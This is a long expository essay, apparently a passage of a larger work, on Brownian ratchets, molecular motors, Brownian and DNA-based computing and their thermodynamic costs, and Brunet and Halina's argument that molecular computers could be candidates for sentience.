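A Brownian ratchet is a device that biases random motion. The science writer Philip Ball gives the classic example in *Thermal motions on the molecular scale are not just useless noise*, in which a particle moves over a sawtooth-shaped energy landscape. Suppose the low points are 10 nanometres apart, and each has a peak 2 nanometres to its right and one 8 nanometres to its left. The peaks are many kT high. An outside device can switch the landscape on and off.

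1. With the landscape on, the particle sits near a low point, because heat rarely carries it over a peak.
2. The device switches the landscape off, and the particle wanders to the left or right with equal probability. The device waits until the typical distance wandered is 4 nanometres.
3. At that time there is a 31 per cent chance that the particle is more than 2 nanometres to the right of where it started, and only a 2 per cent chance that it is more than 8 nanometres to the left.
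4. The device switches the landscape on again. A particle that has passed the place where the right-hand peak appears slides down to the next low point on the right. A particle that has passed the left-hand peak slides to the low point on the left, and all the others slide back to where they began.

Each cycle moves the particle nearly 3 nanometres to the right on average, although nothing pushes it to the right while it wanders. When the landscape comes back on, the particle is usually partway up a slope, and the device supplies the energy that puts it there. The particle loses that energy to the water as it slides down, which is why it doesn't go back.

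If the landscape stayed on permanently, the particle would go nowhere on average. The right-hand peak is closer, but this doesn't make the particle drift to the right, because that side is steeper and the climb is equally high. Neighbouring low points are equally deep, so the particle is equally likely to be in either, and at equilibrium heat carries it along any route between them as often in one direction as in the other. Otherwise, the particle could lift a weight using only the heat of water at a single temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Ball compares the apparent trick to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that opens a door only to molecules travelling in one direction.

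In 1991 Fraser Stoddart and his colleagues made a molecular shuttle, a ring threaded on an axle with two equivalent resting places. Because the places were equivalent, the ring jumped between them at random. Ball (2015) argues in *molecular machines* that the shuttle therefore could do no useful work and "wasn't really a machine at all."

The sawtooth device is an energy ratchet, which needs something outside it to keep changing the conditions. *Recent Advancements in Information Ratchet Design* (Incarbone and De Gioia, 2026) contrasts this with an information ratchet, which keeps working in unchanging conditions as long as it has fuel. The molecule's position or shape affects how fast it reacts with the fuel, and the reaction affects which movements are possible next. Most biological motors appear to be information ratchets.

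### Kinesin

Kinesin is a protein that carries loads through a cell along stiff filaments. It has two heads that take turns holding on to the filament, so biologists say it walks. Lipowsky (2001), in *Movements of Molecular Motors*, says such a motor moves several nanometres for each molecule of fuel and takes about a hundred steps before it comes off, covering roughly a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre).

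Each step kinesin takes is about 8 nanometres long, and a backward pull of about 6 piconewtons stops the motor. Just below that load, it does close to 6 × 8 = 48 piconewton-nanometres of work per step, or about 12 kT. One molecule of ATP supplies about 90 piconewton-nanometres in a cell, so kinesin can turn roughly half of that energy into work. When it pulls against no load, almost all of the energy becomes heat.

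A lightly loaded kinesin takes about 100 steps a second, so its fuel supplies about 9,000 piconewton-nanometres a second, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts. The motor also exchanges energy with the surrounding water. If a protein gains and loses about kT each time collisions reset its speed, roughly every 3 trillionths of a second, this exchange is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ watts, more than 100 million times the power from the fuel. The exchange averages out to zero, so it cannot power the motor, and it is the fuel that gives the motion a direction.

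The fuel also makes it very unlikely that kinesin will exactly reverse a step, which would require moving backwards and reassembling a molecule of ATP. For an unloaded motor, thermodynamics makes this rarer than the forward process by a factor of exp(90/4.1), or about 3 billion. Kinesin steps backwards much more often than this, because it can also do so while splitting another molecule of ATP.

Researchers disagree about how the motor produces force. One view is that splitting ATP causes a power stroke, a large change of shape that pushes the load forward like a lever. The other is that heat moves the free head, and the chemistry only determines where and when it can attach. SCI's *Walking in the nanoworld* describes an experiment that favours the second view. Researchers altered kinesin so that only the part that binds to the filament remained intact, and the wobbly protein walked almost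 as fast as the natural one. The experiment is weaker evidence about force than about movement, because walking speed doesn't show how hard the altered protein could pull.

### Artificial motors that run on chemical fuel

David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester has built much simpler motors that also run on fuel without anyone changing the conditions at each step. One consists of two rings joined by a single bond, with an acid group on each ring. The acid groups are too bulky to pass each other, so without fuel the motor can turn only part of the way round. *Structural Influence of the Chemical Fueling System on a Catalysis-Driven Rotary Molecular* (Liu, Mrad and colleagues, 2025) explains how it completes a turn. A fuel molecule called a carbodiimide reacts with the acid groups and joins them with a short bridge, which lets the rings flip so that the two groups pass each other.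 Water then breaks the bridge, freeing one ring to turn the rest of the way round.

Heat turns the motor in both directions, but chemistry biases it toward one. The motor has two mirror-image shapes. The fuel, and a second substance that helps break the bridge, are also left- or right-handed, so each reacts faster with one of the two shapes. Using the opposite-handed versions reverses the motor's direction.

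Wang, Borsley and colleagues (2025), in *Transducing chemical energy through catalysis by an artificial molecular motor*, attached artificial molecular motors to the polymer chains of a gel. As the motors turned, they twisted the chains round one another, and the gel shrank by about 30 per cent over seven days. Each motor made around five net turns, using about 25 fuel molecules. Fuel with the opposite handedness unwound the chains and then wound them the other way.

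The gel did not contract in either of two control experiments. In one, the chemists blocked the motors from reacting with the fuel. In the other, they used fuel with no handedness, which the motors still consumed efficiently. To work as a ratchet, the motor therefore needs an asymmetry that makes one direction more likely than the other, in addition to thermal noise and a supply of energy.

The gel motor is also relevant to the dispute about power strokes. Its two shapes are mirror images with the same energy, so it has no power stroke, but it still does work against the pull of the twisted chains. This shows that a molecular motor can produce force without a power stroke, but not that muscle proteins do.

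Artificial motors that run on chemical fuel are far slower than biological ones. *A Catalysis-Driven Dual Molecular Motor* (Wang, Olivieri and colleagues, 2025) describes a molecule that combines two motors so that its end rings turn in opposite directions. The two ends at first turned relative to each other at 0.43 rotations per minute, and with a steady supply of fuel they kept up 0.24 rotations per minute for 100 minutes. The rotor of ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of a cell's ATP, can turn more than 100 times a second, which is over 10,000 times faster. Incarbone and De Gioia call the dual motor's rotation the fastest sustained rotation measured for an artificial small-molecule motor, but that can only be true of chemically fuelled motors, since some light-driven ones turn thousands of times a second.

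Greater speed also reduces reliability. The dual motor makes three turns forward for every two backward, and only 10 per cent of the fuel it consumes contributes to a net turn. Liu and colleagues tuned the single motor's fuel so that the motor made 24 forward turns for each backward one and 51 per cent of the fuel supplied contributed to net rotation, but each cycle then took about 40 hours.

These percentages are turns per fuel molecule, so they can't be compared with kinesin's efficiency of about one half, which is work divided by energy. The single motor's work can be roughly estimated from its bias. In a test with a model of the gel motor, the ratio of forward to backward turns was about 2.3 to 1. A load that requires work W per turn divides this ratio by exp(W/kT), so the motor should stall when W = kT ln 2.3, or about 3.5 piconewton-nanometres. That corresponds to a force of about 1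 piconewton at half a nanometre from the axis, compared with 6 piconewtons for kinesin.

Each net turn in the gel used about five fuel molecules. Even if each molecule released only as much energy as ATP does in a cell, the motor would convert less than 1 per cent of that energy into work. Incarbone and De Gioia describe an artificial pump that runs on a similar fuel and moves an acid from one body of water to another, with an estimated efficiency of 0.35 per cent. They also write that the power outputs of artificial motors can "begin to rival" those of biological ones, but they give no figure, and the speeds and forces of these motors suggest otherwise.

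The gel motor and the dual motor have two of Godfrey-Smith's three features, the scale and the thermal noise of metabolism, but only partly have the third, watery surroundings. The gel motor runs in a mixture of eight parts dioxane, an organic solvent, to five parts water, and the dual motor runs in equal parts of each. Each motor also does only one simple thing. Other designs bring artificial motors closer to cell chemistry. *Redox-powered autonomous directional C-C bond rotation under enzyme control* (Berreur, Watts and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a motor whose rotation is controlled by enzymes.

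### Whether these devices are machines

Moore thinks it is a mistake to call the ribosome a machine. He takes a machine to be something whose parts move together predictably, so that when a gear turns, the shaft attached to it turns too. A ribosome almost never does exactly the same thing twice. It also depends on heat to carry it over energy barriers. In principle, a clock could run at absolute zero, but a ribosome would do nothing, even if the water around it stayed liquid.

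Hoffmann readily calls such molecules machines, and says that the nanoscale is where machines run themselves. His review *How molecular motors extract order from chaos (a key issues review)* (2016) also uses the word, and explains molecular motors by thermal ratchets. He and Moore therefore seem to agree about what the molecules do, and Godfrey-Smith concludes that they disagree only about how broadly to use "machine". Many biophysicists use the word as Hoffmann does. *Simulation of Complex Biomolecular Systems* (Bock, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the same journal as Moore's earlier objection, calls the ribosome a "prototypic nanomachine".

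Moore's definition would also be hard to apply to molecular motors as a group. Incarbone and De Gioia report that one type of helicase, a protein that unwinds DNA, keeps its chemical reaction tightly coupled to its movement even against an opposing force, while the coupling in kinesin is looser. If tight coupling makes something a machine, some molecular motors come much closer to being machines than others.

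But Moore also worries that people who hear "machine" will expect to understand a ribosome by watching its parts move, as they could with a machine for making candy bars. In a realistic film of a ribosome, he says, 99.99 per cent of the motion would be random fluctuation with no connection to its function. The ribosome is driven forward by a difference in free energy (the energy available to do work) between its possible shapes, which a film doesn't show. Someone could accept Hoffmann's broad use of "machine" and still think Moore is right about how to explain a ribosome.

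Godfrey-Smith uses the same contrast against an old argument about minds. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, and argued that a visitor inside would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a visitor to a cell would see a storm in which charge and shape bias countless random movements. He thinks this should make us trust our intuitions less about what matter can do. But the storm doesn't explain perception either, and he accepts that an explanation would have to work at another level of description. He also rejects the idea that so much spontaneous activity should persuade us that all matter has a mind.

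Whether artificial molecular motors count as machines makes little difference to Brunet and Halina's argument. If Moore is right, they are not strictly machines, and a sentient one would not be a sentient machine. But people would still have made it, and it would still have the features that Godfrey-Smith found in living matter. The physical difference between molecular devices and larger machines matters more. If someone doubts that machines could be sentient because they are rigid and predictable, that reason doesn't apply to molecular devices.

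### Whether only this scale allows autonomous devices

Hoffmann claims that devices of this kind can work "completely autonomously" only at the scale and in the chemical surroundings of metabolism. Godfrey-Smith says this is because matter there moves spontaneously and energy changes form easily. He thinks life could not have arisen on dry land from parts as large as those of familiar machines.

This is persuasive as a claim about the origin of life. Before life existed, nothing could have assembled the parts of an organism or set them in motion, so the parts had to meet and react on their own. In water, a protein 6 nanometres wide takes about a quarter of a microsecond to drift a distance equal to its own width. A ball a millimetre wide, suspended in perfectly still water, would take about 36 years to drift its own width. Wind and waves can also bring large objects together, but not in the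 many precise contacts that chemistry needs.

Godfrey-Smith favors the view that life emerged when disorderly networks of reactions became more orderly, though he stresses that the evidence is very uncertain. He doubts older models in which life began with a handful of reactions, because real chemicals also react with one another in many ways these models left out. If he is right, the molecular storm gave early life many reactions to work with as well as a source of motion.

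The claim is too strong if it means that nothing larger can organise itself. Flames and hurricanes have a recognisable structure and keep going without anyone running them. But they do not have many parts that each do a different job, so Hoffmann could reply that they are not devices.

*The Hidden Charm of Life* points out that the autonomous machines people have built are all larger than cells. A solar-powered robot can collect its own energy and find its way around for months, and none of its movements depend on thermal noise. People had to assemble the robot and will have to repair it, so Hoffmann could say that it is not completely autonomous. By that standard, Leigh's motors are not completely autonomous either, since chemists make them and supply their fuel.

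Godfrey-Smith leaves open the possibility that, once life exists in a form that chemistry makes easy, living things could make artefacts that relate to energy and self-maintenance in other ways. A builder can put parts together and protect them from conditions in which they would never have assembled themselves. The special physics of the nanoscale is therefore a good reason to expect life to begin there, but it doesn't show that everything with a mind has to work there too. Showing that would require a further argument that the constant random motion of molecules at this scale contributes something to experience, beyond making life possible.

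## How molecular machines compute

A Brownian ratchet gives random motion a direction, and the same method can carry a machine through the steps of a calculation. In the 1970s the physicist Charles Bennett compared RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, with a Turing machine (Al-Hashimi, 2023, *Turing, von Neumann, and the computational architecture of biological machines*). A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a long tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and what internal state the machine enters next. This simple device can carry out any computation that a modern computer can.

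RNA polymerase moves along DNA as if along a tape, adding one unit of RNA for each unit of DNA it passes. Heat moves the enzyme, which sometimes goes backwards and removes the unit it has just added. It moves forwards on average because the cell keeps the building blocks of RNA plentiful. Bennett thought that molecules working in this way could compute with very little energy.

### Bennett's Brownian computer

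In a Brownian computer, each logical state of the calculation is a physical arrangement of molecules. Low energy barriers separate each state from the ones before and after it, and much higher barriers block every other change. Heat carries the machine over the low barriers in both directions, so it wanders back and forth through the calculation.

Using a small amount of energy, e, on each step makes the machine more likely to step forward than backward. *Thermodynamics of stochastic Turing machines* (Strasberg, Cerrillo and colleagues, 2015) works out the mathematics for a Turing machine of this kind, in which a forward step is exp(e/kT) times as likely as a backward one.

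- If e is 1 kT, the ratio is about 2.7. Out of 100 steps, about 73 go forward and 27 go back, for a net gain of 46.
- If e is 5 kT, the ratio is about 148, so fewer than 1 step in 100 goes back.

Using more energy therefore makes the computer faster. In the model that Strasberg and colleagues used, the bias makes forward steps faster and backward steps slower by the same factor. The average speed is 2Γ sinh(e/2kT), where Γ is the rate of steps in each direction without bias. Raising e tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 kT, makes the computer about ten times faster, and raising it fivefold, from 1 to 5 kT, makes it nearly twelve times faster. If the bias only slowed backward steps and didn't change forward ones, raising e from 1 to 5 kT would add less than 60 per cent to the speed. On either assumption, once e is well below 1 kT, halving the energy roughly halves the speed.

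A computer with no bias can still finish, but only by chance. Utsumi, Golubev and Peper (2023) found in *Thermodynamic cost of Brownian computers in the stochastic thermodynamics of resetting* that its running time grows as the square of the number of states. A calculation with 1,000 steps would take about a million random moves, compared with about 2,200 with a bias of 1 kT per step.

A backward step undoes the last operation, and the next forward step redoes it. The running time varies from one run to the next, but the computer still reaches the intended answer, as *Computation time and thermodynamic uncertainty relation of Brownian circuits* (2022) explains for one type of Brownian circuit.

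This is simplest if each state could have come from only one earlier state. Ordinary programs don't have this property. A program that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 has lost the numbers it added, so a machine wandering backwards might go to 4 and 1 instead. Bennett showed that a machine can avoid this problem by recording each step on an extra tape, copying the answer to a separate place, and then running the whole calculation in reverse, which clears the record. This takes about four times as many steps as the original program.

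Brownian computers don't have to be wet or even molecular. Engineers have proposed building them from circuits that pass electrons one at a time, or from skyrmions, which are tiny whirls of magnetisation in a solid. Such a machine would depend on thermal noise but have none of a cell's watery chemistry, so a system can have some of Godfrey-Smith's three features without having all of them.

### The minimum cost of a calculation

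In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always produces heat, at least kT ln 2 for each bit (a single 0 or 1), or about 2.8 piconewton-nanometres at room temperature. Because Bennett's reversible machine erases nothing, Bennett concluded that it could in principle run on arbitrarily little energy if it ran slowly enough. Richard Feynman checked the argument and agreed that there was no minimum energy.

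The philosopher of physics John Norton objected that Brownian computation is thermodynamically irreversible. He compared the computer to a single gas molecule released from a small compartment into a large box. The molecule wanders until it could be anywhere in the box, so its entropy (roughly, the spread over possible states) increases even though no energy is lost. A computer without a bias likewise spreads out over its possible states. With a million states, the entropy rises by k times the natural logarithm of a million, or about 13.8 k. Returning the computer to its starting state for reuse takes at least 13.8 kT of work.

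The machine also has to stay at the answer long enough for someone to read it. One solution is to make the final state a trap with a much lower energy than the others. Norton's formula, which Utsumi and colleagues quote, puts the total energy needed at about 18.4 kT for a 99 per cent chance of finding the million-state computer in its final state. Complete certainty would require an infinitely deep trap.

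Utsumi and colleagues avoid the infinite dissipation by stopping the computer the first time it reaches the answer, so it needs no trap. Resetting it still takes energy of about kT times the logarithm of the number of states. Strasberg and colleagues find that a small enough bias can bring the computer's rate of entropy production arbitrarily close to zero, as Bennett said, but that the total entropy produced still grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, as Norton said. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) supports Norton more firmly and attributes Bennett's mistake to tracking energy instead of entropy.

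Norton seems to be right that the computer always dissipates some energy. But the total grows only logarithmically with the length of the calculation, so the energy per step becomes negligible in a long one. For the million-state computer, the reset takes less energy than the roughly 20 kT that a cell gets from one molecule of ATP. The dispute also has little bearing on sentience, because Brunet and Halina need the example to show only that heat can drive a calculation, which Norton does not deny.

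### Logic gates made of DNA

Nobody has built Bennett's molecular Turing machine, but chemists have built many simpler computers from DNA. Leonard Adleman made the first in 1994, when he used DNA strands to find a route that visited every city on a map once. Most later designs use a reaction called strand displacement.

A strand of DNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, called A, T, C and G. A sticks to T, and C sticks to G. Two strands with matching sequences bind to form a double helix, and longer matches bind more strongly. In strand displacement, one strand takes another's place in a double helix.

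1. A short strand is bound to a longer one, leaving a few letters of the longer strand exposed. Chemists call this exposed stretch a toehold. It is often only five letters long.
2. An incoming strand that matches the whole of the longer strand drifts by and binds to the toehold.
3. The two rival strands now compete for the remaining letters. Heat opens a pair of letters at the boundary between them, and either strand can take the vacant place. The boundary wanders back and forth.
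4. When the boundary reaches the far end, the old strand comes loose and floats away.

The third step resembles Bennett's computer without a bias. Each exchange replaces a pair of letters with an identical pair, so the energy barely changes. If the contested stretch is 20 letters long, the boundary needs about 400 random exchanges (20 squared) to cross it. The toehold keeps the incoming strand attached in the meantime.

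The length of the toehold also sets the speed of the reaction. In a network that Kevin Cherry and Lulu Qian describe in *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks* (2018), two extra toehold letters made one reaction roughly 100 times faster than another, or about ten times faster per letter. Rates depend exponentially on energy, so a tenfold increase per letter corresponds to about 2.3 kT of extra binding energy.

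The strand that floats away can start another displacement elsewhere, which makes it possible to build circuits. An AND gate, for example, should produce an output only if inputs A and B are both present. It can be built from a long strand that holds two shorter ones, a cover and the output. At first only the toehold for A is exposed. When A arrives, it displaces the cover and exposes a second toehold, where B can bind and displace the output. An OR gate is easier, because the designer can mix two kinds of molecule that release the same output, one in response to A and the other in response to B.

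To read the result, chemists add a pair of strands, one carrying a dye and the other a chemical that keeps the dye dark. The output strand separates the pair, and the test tube glows.

### Concentrations as weights and signals

In an artificial neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. A DNA network can represent all of these numbers as concentrations. Cherry and Qian's design is a winner-take-all network, in which only the neuron with the largest total produces an output.

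One of their smaller networks distinguishes the letters L and T on a grid of nine pixels. Each black pixel has an input strand, and white pixels have none. The L and the T each have five black pixels. For each black pixel in the L, the test tube contains one unit of a weight molecule that links that pixel to the L neuron, and the T has similar molecules. When an input strand binds to one of its weight molecules, it displaces an intermediate strand. A fuel strand then frees the input strand to repeat the reaction, so even a little input eventually converts all the matching weight molecules. The final amount of the intermediate strand therefore equals the weight.

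Other gates convert all the intermediate strands for L into one common strand, and those for T into another. The concentration of each common strand is the total for that letter. If the input is an L with one corner missing, the L total is 4 units and the T total is 2.

The next reaction subtracts the smaller total from the larger. It uses a molecule called an annihilator, which has a toehold at each end, one for the L strand and one for the T strand. Either strand alone can only get halfway along the annihilator and soon falls off. If both are there at once, they meet in the middle and split the annihilator into two useless pieces, which uses up both strands. The strands disappear in pairs until only 2 units of L are left. A slower reaction then amplifies the remaining L to a standard level, and the tube glows in the colour for L.

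A concentration can't be negative, so an input in this scheme can't directly count against a category. *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* lists this as a limit of such networks. Designers can work around this by using two kinds of strand for each signal, one for 0 and one for 1, but that takes many more molecules.

Using concentrations also removes most of the randomness from the result. In the larger experiments, a typical signal strand is present at 100 nanomolar in a fifth of a millilitre of liquid, or about 12 trillion copies. Each copy moves at random, but the random variation in a count of that size is less than one part in a million. The network relies on thermal noise for every reaction, yet its output is about as predictable as that of ordinary chemistry. Bennett's computer, by contrast, is a single machine whose position on its path fluctuates.

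### What DNA networks have done

Qian, Erik Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck built the first DNA neural network of this general kind in 2011. It was a Hopfield network of four artificial neurons, each connected to the others. A Hopfield network is an associative memory, so it can recover a whole stored pattern from part of one. According to Cherry's *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks* (2024), the 2011 network could recall four patterns of four bits each. Cherry thinks it would be very hard to go beyond four bits with this design, because every neuron affects every other and the network has to update itself many times.

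Winner-take-all networks are easier to enlarge. In 2018 Cherry and Qian tested theirs on handwritten digits from a standard collection, each converted to a 100-pixel grid with exactly 20 black pixels. They set the weights on an ordinary computer by averaging 100 examples of each digit. The network that distinguished 6 from 7 needed 184 kinds of molecule to handle every possible input. It correctly classified all 36 test patterns, including some with 30 pixels changed, in about eight hours.

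A larger network used 305 kinds of molecule to distinguish the digits 1 to 9. It classified all 99 test patterns correctly, with readings taken at least 24 hours after the inputs were added.

Cherry and Qian chose test patterns that they expected to work, so these perfect scores should be read with care. The choice matters little for 6 and 7, since about 90 per cent of the digits in the collection were far enough from the borderline. The nine-digit network could classify only 47 per cent of the digits even in theory, and about half of those were clear enough to try in the laboratory. It could therefore be expected to classify only 23 per cent of the collection reliably. That is about twice as good as guessing among nine digits, and far worse than a simple program on an ordinary computer.

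The network also has no information about where the pixels are. If someone shuffled all 100 pixels in the same way for the memories and the inputs, the chemistry would not change. This is why the network can fail to recognize a digit that is shifted to one side. A later DNA network of another type, which does use the arrangement of the pixels, sorted 144-bit patterns into 32 categories but needed several separate stages, according to the review *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots*.

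#### Pattern recognition by self-assembly

Molecules can also classify patterns as they assemble into larger structures. *Pattern recognition in the nucleation kinetics of non-equilibrium self-assembly* (Evans, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with DNA tiles, small pieces of DNA whose edges stick only to certain other tiles. The team designed 917 kinds of tile that could assemble into three shapes, called H, A and M. Many of the tiles could be part of all three shapes, but had different neighbours in each.

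The input is a picture of 30 by 30 pixels. Each pixel corresponds to a kind of tile, and its brightness sets how much of that tile goes into the tube. As the tube cools, a shape can grow only after enough neighbouring tiles have come together by chance to form a stable seed. How often a seed forms depends very steeply on the concentration of its tiles. If a seed needs eight tiles, doubling the concentration of all eight makes it form about 256 (2⁸) times as often. A shape in which the abundant tiles are neighbours therefore starts first and uses up tiles that the other shapes need.

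The group used a computer to match pixels to tiles so that 18 pictures would fall into three categories. The molecules classified all 18 correctly, which the researchers confirmed with fluorescence and with a microscope that traces the shape of the assembled molecules by touch. Each run took about 150 hours. In Caltech's *Molecular Self-Assembly Can "Think" Like a Neural Network*, Arvind Murugan, a member of the group, compares the process with the place cells of the hippocampus, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular location. He is comparing the mathematics of the two systems. Murugan also suggests, in a report by Pasadena Now, that similar processes might be making hidden decisions in ordinary biological assembly. If so, quite simple matter can classify patterns, and this ability tells us little about whether a system has a mind.

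#### Networks that learn from examples

In all of these experiments, an electronic computer did the learning and chemists then mixed the molecules to match. *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (Cherry and Qian, 2025) describes a network that learns in the test tube. The network starts with its weight molecules switched off. A training example consists of strands for the black pixels and a strand for the correct label. These release activator strands, which switch on the weight molecules that link those pixels to that label. A pixel that is black in many examples of a digit ends up with a larger active weight, so the chemistry does something like the averaging that a computer did in 2018.

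The same set of molecules can learn different pairs of digits, depending on the examples it receives. Caltech's *DNA-Based Neural Network Learns from Examples to Solve Problems* describes a network that glows red for 0 and blue for 1, and reports over a thousand types of DNA strand. The blog post *A Profile in Courage* estimates the number at 1,200 and reports that the memories lasted at least several days, or months if the DNA was frozen.

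*A Profile in Courage* reports modest accuracy, between 53 and 81 per cent depending on the digit. If those are plain success rates on a choice between two digits, the lowest is hardly better than guessing. A network can't be reset, so it learns and gives an answer only once. It also can't learn the way most electronic networks do, by correcting its weights after a mistake.

This is still an advance on the 2018 network, because the system's history now determines how it responds. But the change is much more limited than the way neurons change through use, which Godfrey-Smith emphasises. The system changes only during a separate training stage, and only by switching on weights that its designers had already included.

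*Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron* describes a more recent DNA network whose connections depend on acidity. It has 64 inputs and four hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the output. In fairly alkaline conditions, none of the connections work. Two of the hidden neurons are partly connected at pH 7 and gain more inputs at pH 6, and the other two need even more acidic conditions. Acidity can rearrange the network after the chemists have mixed it, but the network isn't learning, because the designers fixed every threshold in advance.

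### Computing with fluctuating single molecules

The 2025 preprint *Brownian DNA Computing* describes devices closer to Bennett's idea. They are built on DNA origami, a flat platform made by using many short DNA strands to fold a long one. The platform holds several "molecular balances". In general, heat tips a small part of such a balance back and forth between positions, and an input makes one position more likely than another. The balances are linked, so the state of one affects the others.

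The researchers built several logic gates in this way, including a half-adder, which adds two binary digits. A half-adder needs two outputs, a sum and a carry, because 1 plus 1 is 10 in binary. They also built a gate that gives a different level of brightness for each of the four combinations of two inputs, so one device contains the results of all the basic logic operations.

Fluorescent probes show the state of individual devices. Observed individually, a balance fluctuates, more like one ion channel in a cell membrane than like a chemical reaction in a flask. A single reading can therefore mislead, so a user has to watch long enough to see which position the device occupies most often. A half-adder is also a tiny circuit. An ordinary processor contains the equivalent of many thousands of them and uses each one billions of times a second.

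### What theory allows

Chemistry can in principle compute anything an electronic computer can. In 2008 David Soloveichik, Matthew Cook, Winfree and Bruck proved this for chemical reaction networks, which are lists of reactions among a fixed set of molecule types in a well-mixed solution. The result holds only if the network is allowed a small chance of error.

The proof uses the number of molecules of a given type to store a number. A reaction that makes one more molecule adds 1, and a reaction that uses one up subtracts 1. Checking whether the number is zero is the hard part, because the absence of a molecule can't set off a reaction. The network therefore runs two competing reactions, one that uses up a molecule of that type if any are left and a much slower "clock" reaction. If the clock reaction finishes first, the network carries on as if the number were zero.

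Sometimes the clock finishes first even though a molecule remains, and the calculation goes wrong. The network can make this less likely by slowing its clock after every check, though each check then takes longer than the last. If the chance of error is 1 in 1,000 at the first check and halves at each one after that, the total chance of error stays below 1 in 500, however long the calculation is. If no error at all is acceptable, networks of this kind can compute only a much smaller range of functions.

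The result applies to DNA as well as to chemistry in general. *Computing mathematical functions with chemical reactions via stochastic logic* notes that DNA strand displacement can imitate any set of abstract reactions, so a designer can write the reactions and then find DNA sequences that implement them.

Storing large numbers by counting molecules is wasteful. A computer can store any whole number below 2¹⁰⁰ in 100 bits. A chemical network that counted molecules might need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them, which would weigh 38 tonnes even if each were as light as a water molecule. Bennett's design avoids this problem by storing information in the order of the units along a chain, as cells do in DNA.

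### What limits practice

Existing DNA computers are slow mainly because their molecules have to meet before they can react. At the rate Cherry gives, a strand with a seven-letter toehold takes about 5 seconds to meet its partner successfully when the partner is at 100 nanomolar. A five-letter toehold makes the reaction about 100 times slower, and the input strands in the 2018 digit network were 20 times more dilute. Together, these factors give a wait of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The whole calculation took eight hours, which is plausible because it contains several such reactions in a row.

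Higher concentrations would speed up the reactions but also cause more mistakes. Cherry and Qian found that when both competitors in a winner-take-all network were strong, more of the losing strand survived and produced a false signal. Gates also leak, releasing some of their output when no input is present. This can happen when heat briefly opens the ends of a double helix and gives another strand somewhere to bind. Designers add a few extra letters to hold the ends closed, which reduces leakage but does not stop it.

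The number of different parts is another obstacle. A winner-take-all network that stores m patterns of n bits needs up to nm + 2n + 4m + m(m − 1)/2 kinds of molecule. For nine patterns of 100 bits this comes to 1,172, which Cherry and Qian cut to 305 by sorting the digits into groups in two different ways and storing only part of each pattern. For 1,000 patterns of the same length, the total is more than 600,000, mostly annihilators, because every pair of competitors needs its own. Each part must also react with its intended partners and nothing else. Only a limited number of short sequences differ enough from one another to avoid unintended reactions, which chemists call cross-talk.

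Cherry tried to reduce the damage from cross-talk in an early version of the learning network by assigning similar sequences to neighbouring pixels, so that a stray reaction would only blur the image. The cross-talk was still too great. *A Profile in Courage* recounts that he and Qian identified seven connected problems, could solve each only by making others worse, and abandoned the design after three years of work.

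He suggests a different way to choose a winner that would need fewer parts. The competing strands would use a shared, limited resource to make more of themselves while steadily breaking down. The number of parts would grow in proportion to the number of competitors. But the supply and the rate of breakdown would have to be carefully balanced, and the method would work only over a limited range of concentrations.

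Most strand-displacement circuits also run only once, because the reactions use up their fuel and approach equilibrium. Some designs can keep running for as long as they have supplies because they include enzymes that continually make and destroy DNA strands. Protein networks inside living cells could also keep running, because the cell replaces their parts. *A synthetic protein-level neural network in mammalian cells* describes a winner-take-all network of this type, but that network relies on a living cell's metabolism, so it isn't an artificial molecular system in the sense used here.

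Present DNA networks also use far more energy than the limits that Bennett and Norton argued about. The 2018 network uses roughly 12 trillion fuel strands in its final amplifying step alone to report one bit, whether a digit is a 6 or a 7. Even if each strand's reaction dissipated only 1 kT, the total would be more than 10 trillion times Landauer's limit for erasing one bit. Most of that energy goes into making the answer bright enough to see, so a device that only had to pass its result to a neighbouring molecule could use far less.

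## The argument that molecular computers are candidates for sentience

DNA circuits run in water, their parts are only a few nanometres across, and every reaction in them depends on random motion. Brunet and Halina argue from this kind of resemblance between molecular computers and living cells. In numbered steps, their argument is roughly this:

1. Sentience depends on the fine-grained activities of living organisms, and specifically on the scale, context and stochasticity (randomness) of those activities.
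2. Molecular machines such as Brownian computers are analogous to metabolic activity in scale, context and stochasticity.
3. Molecular machines can serve as the basis of artificial intelligence.
4. If a machine has these features and can also support intelligent behaviour, the reason for excluding ordinary computers does not exclude it.
5. Molecular machines are therefore candidates for sentience.

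Brunet and Halina give steps 1 to 3 and the conclusion in their abstract. Step 4 is a reconstruction of what connects them. Because they take step 1 from Godfrey-Smith, the conclusion depends on his account or one like it. Someone who thinks fine details don't matter to sentience will judge a molecular computer the same way as a silicon one.

Without the claim about artificial intelligence in step 3, the argument would prove far too much. The enzymes in laundry detergent have all three features, since they are a few nanometres across, work in water and rely on thermal motion to reach stains, but nobody thinks detergent is a candidate for sentience. Brunet and Halina need molecular machines that could also be the basis of something intelligent. This is possible in theory, because chemical networks can compute anything an electronic computer can if we allow a small chance of error.

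Brunet and Halina also say that contemporary machines meet the criteria. Nobody has built Bennett's molecular Turing machine, so their claim depends on what counts as a Brownian computer. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) informally counts DNA strand displacement circuits and self-assembling DNA tiles as Brownian computers. In that broader sense, Brownian computers have existed for decades.

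### Machines that lack one or more of the features

One way to test the three features is to look at machines that have some of them but not others.

Many ordinary processors contain a small circuit that amplifies thermal noise to make random numbers. Some experimental circuits depend on noise much more. They use tiny magnets that heat causes to flip at random between two directions. If heat pushes such a magnet toward flipping a billion times a second, an energy barrier of 40 kT will typically hold it in place for about seven years, and a barrier of 10 kT for about 20 microseconds. Engineers choose the high barrier for memory and the low one for computing with noise, where they connect the magnets so that their random flips search for the solution to a problem.

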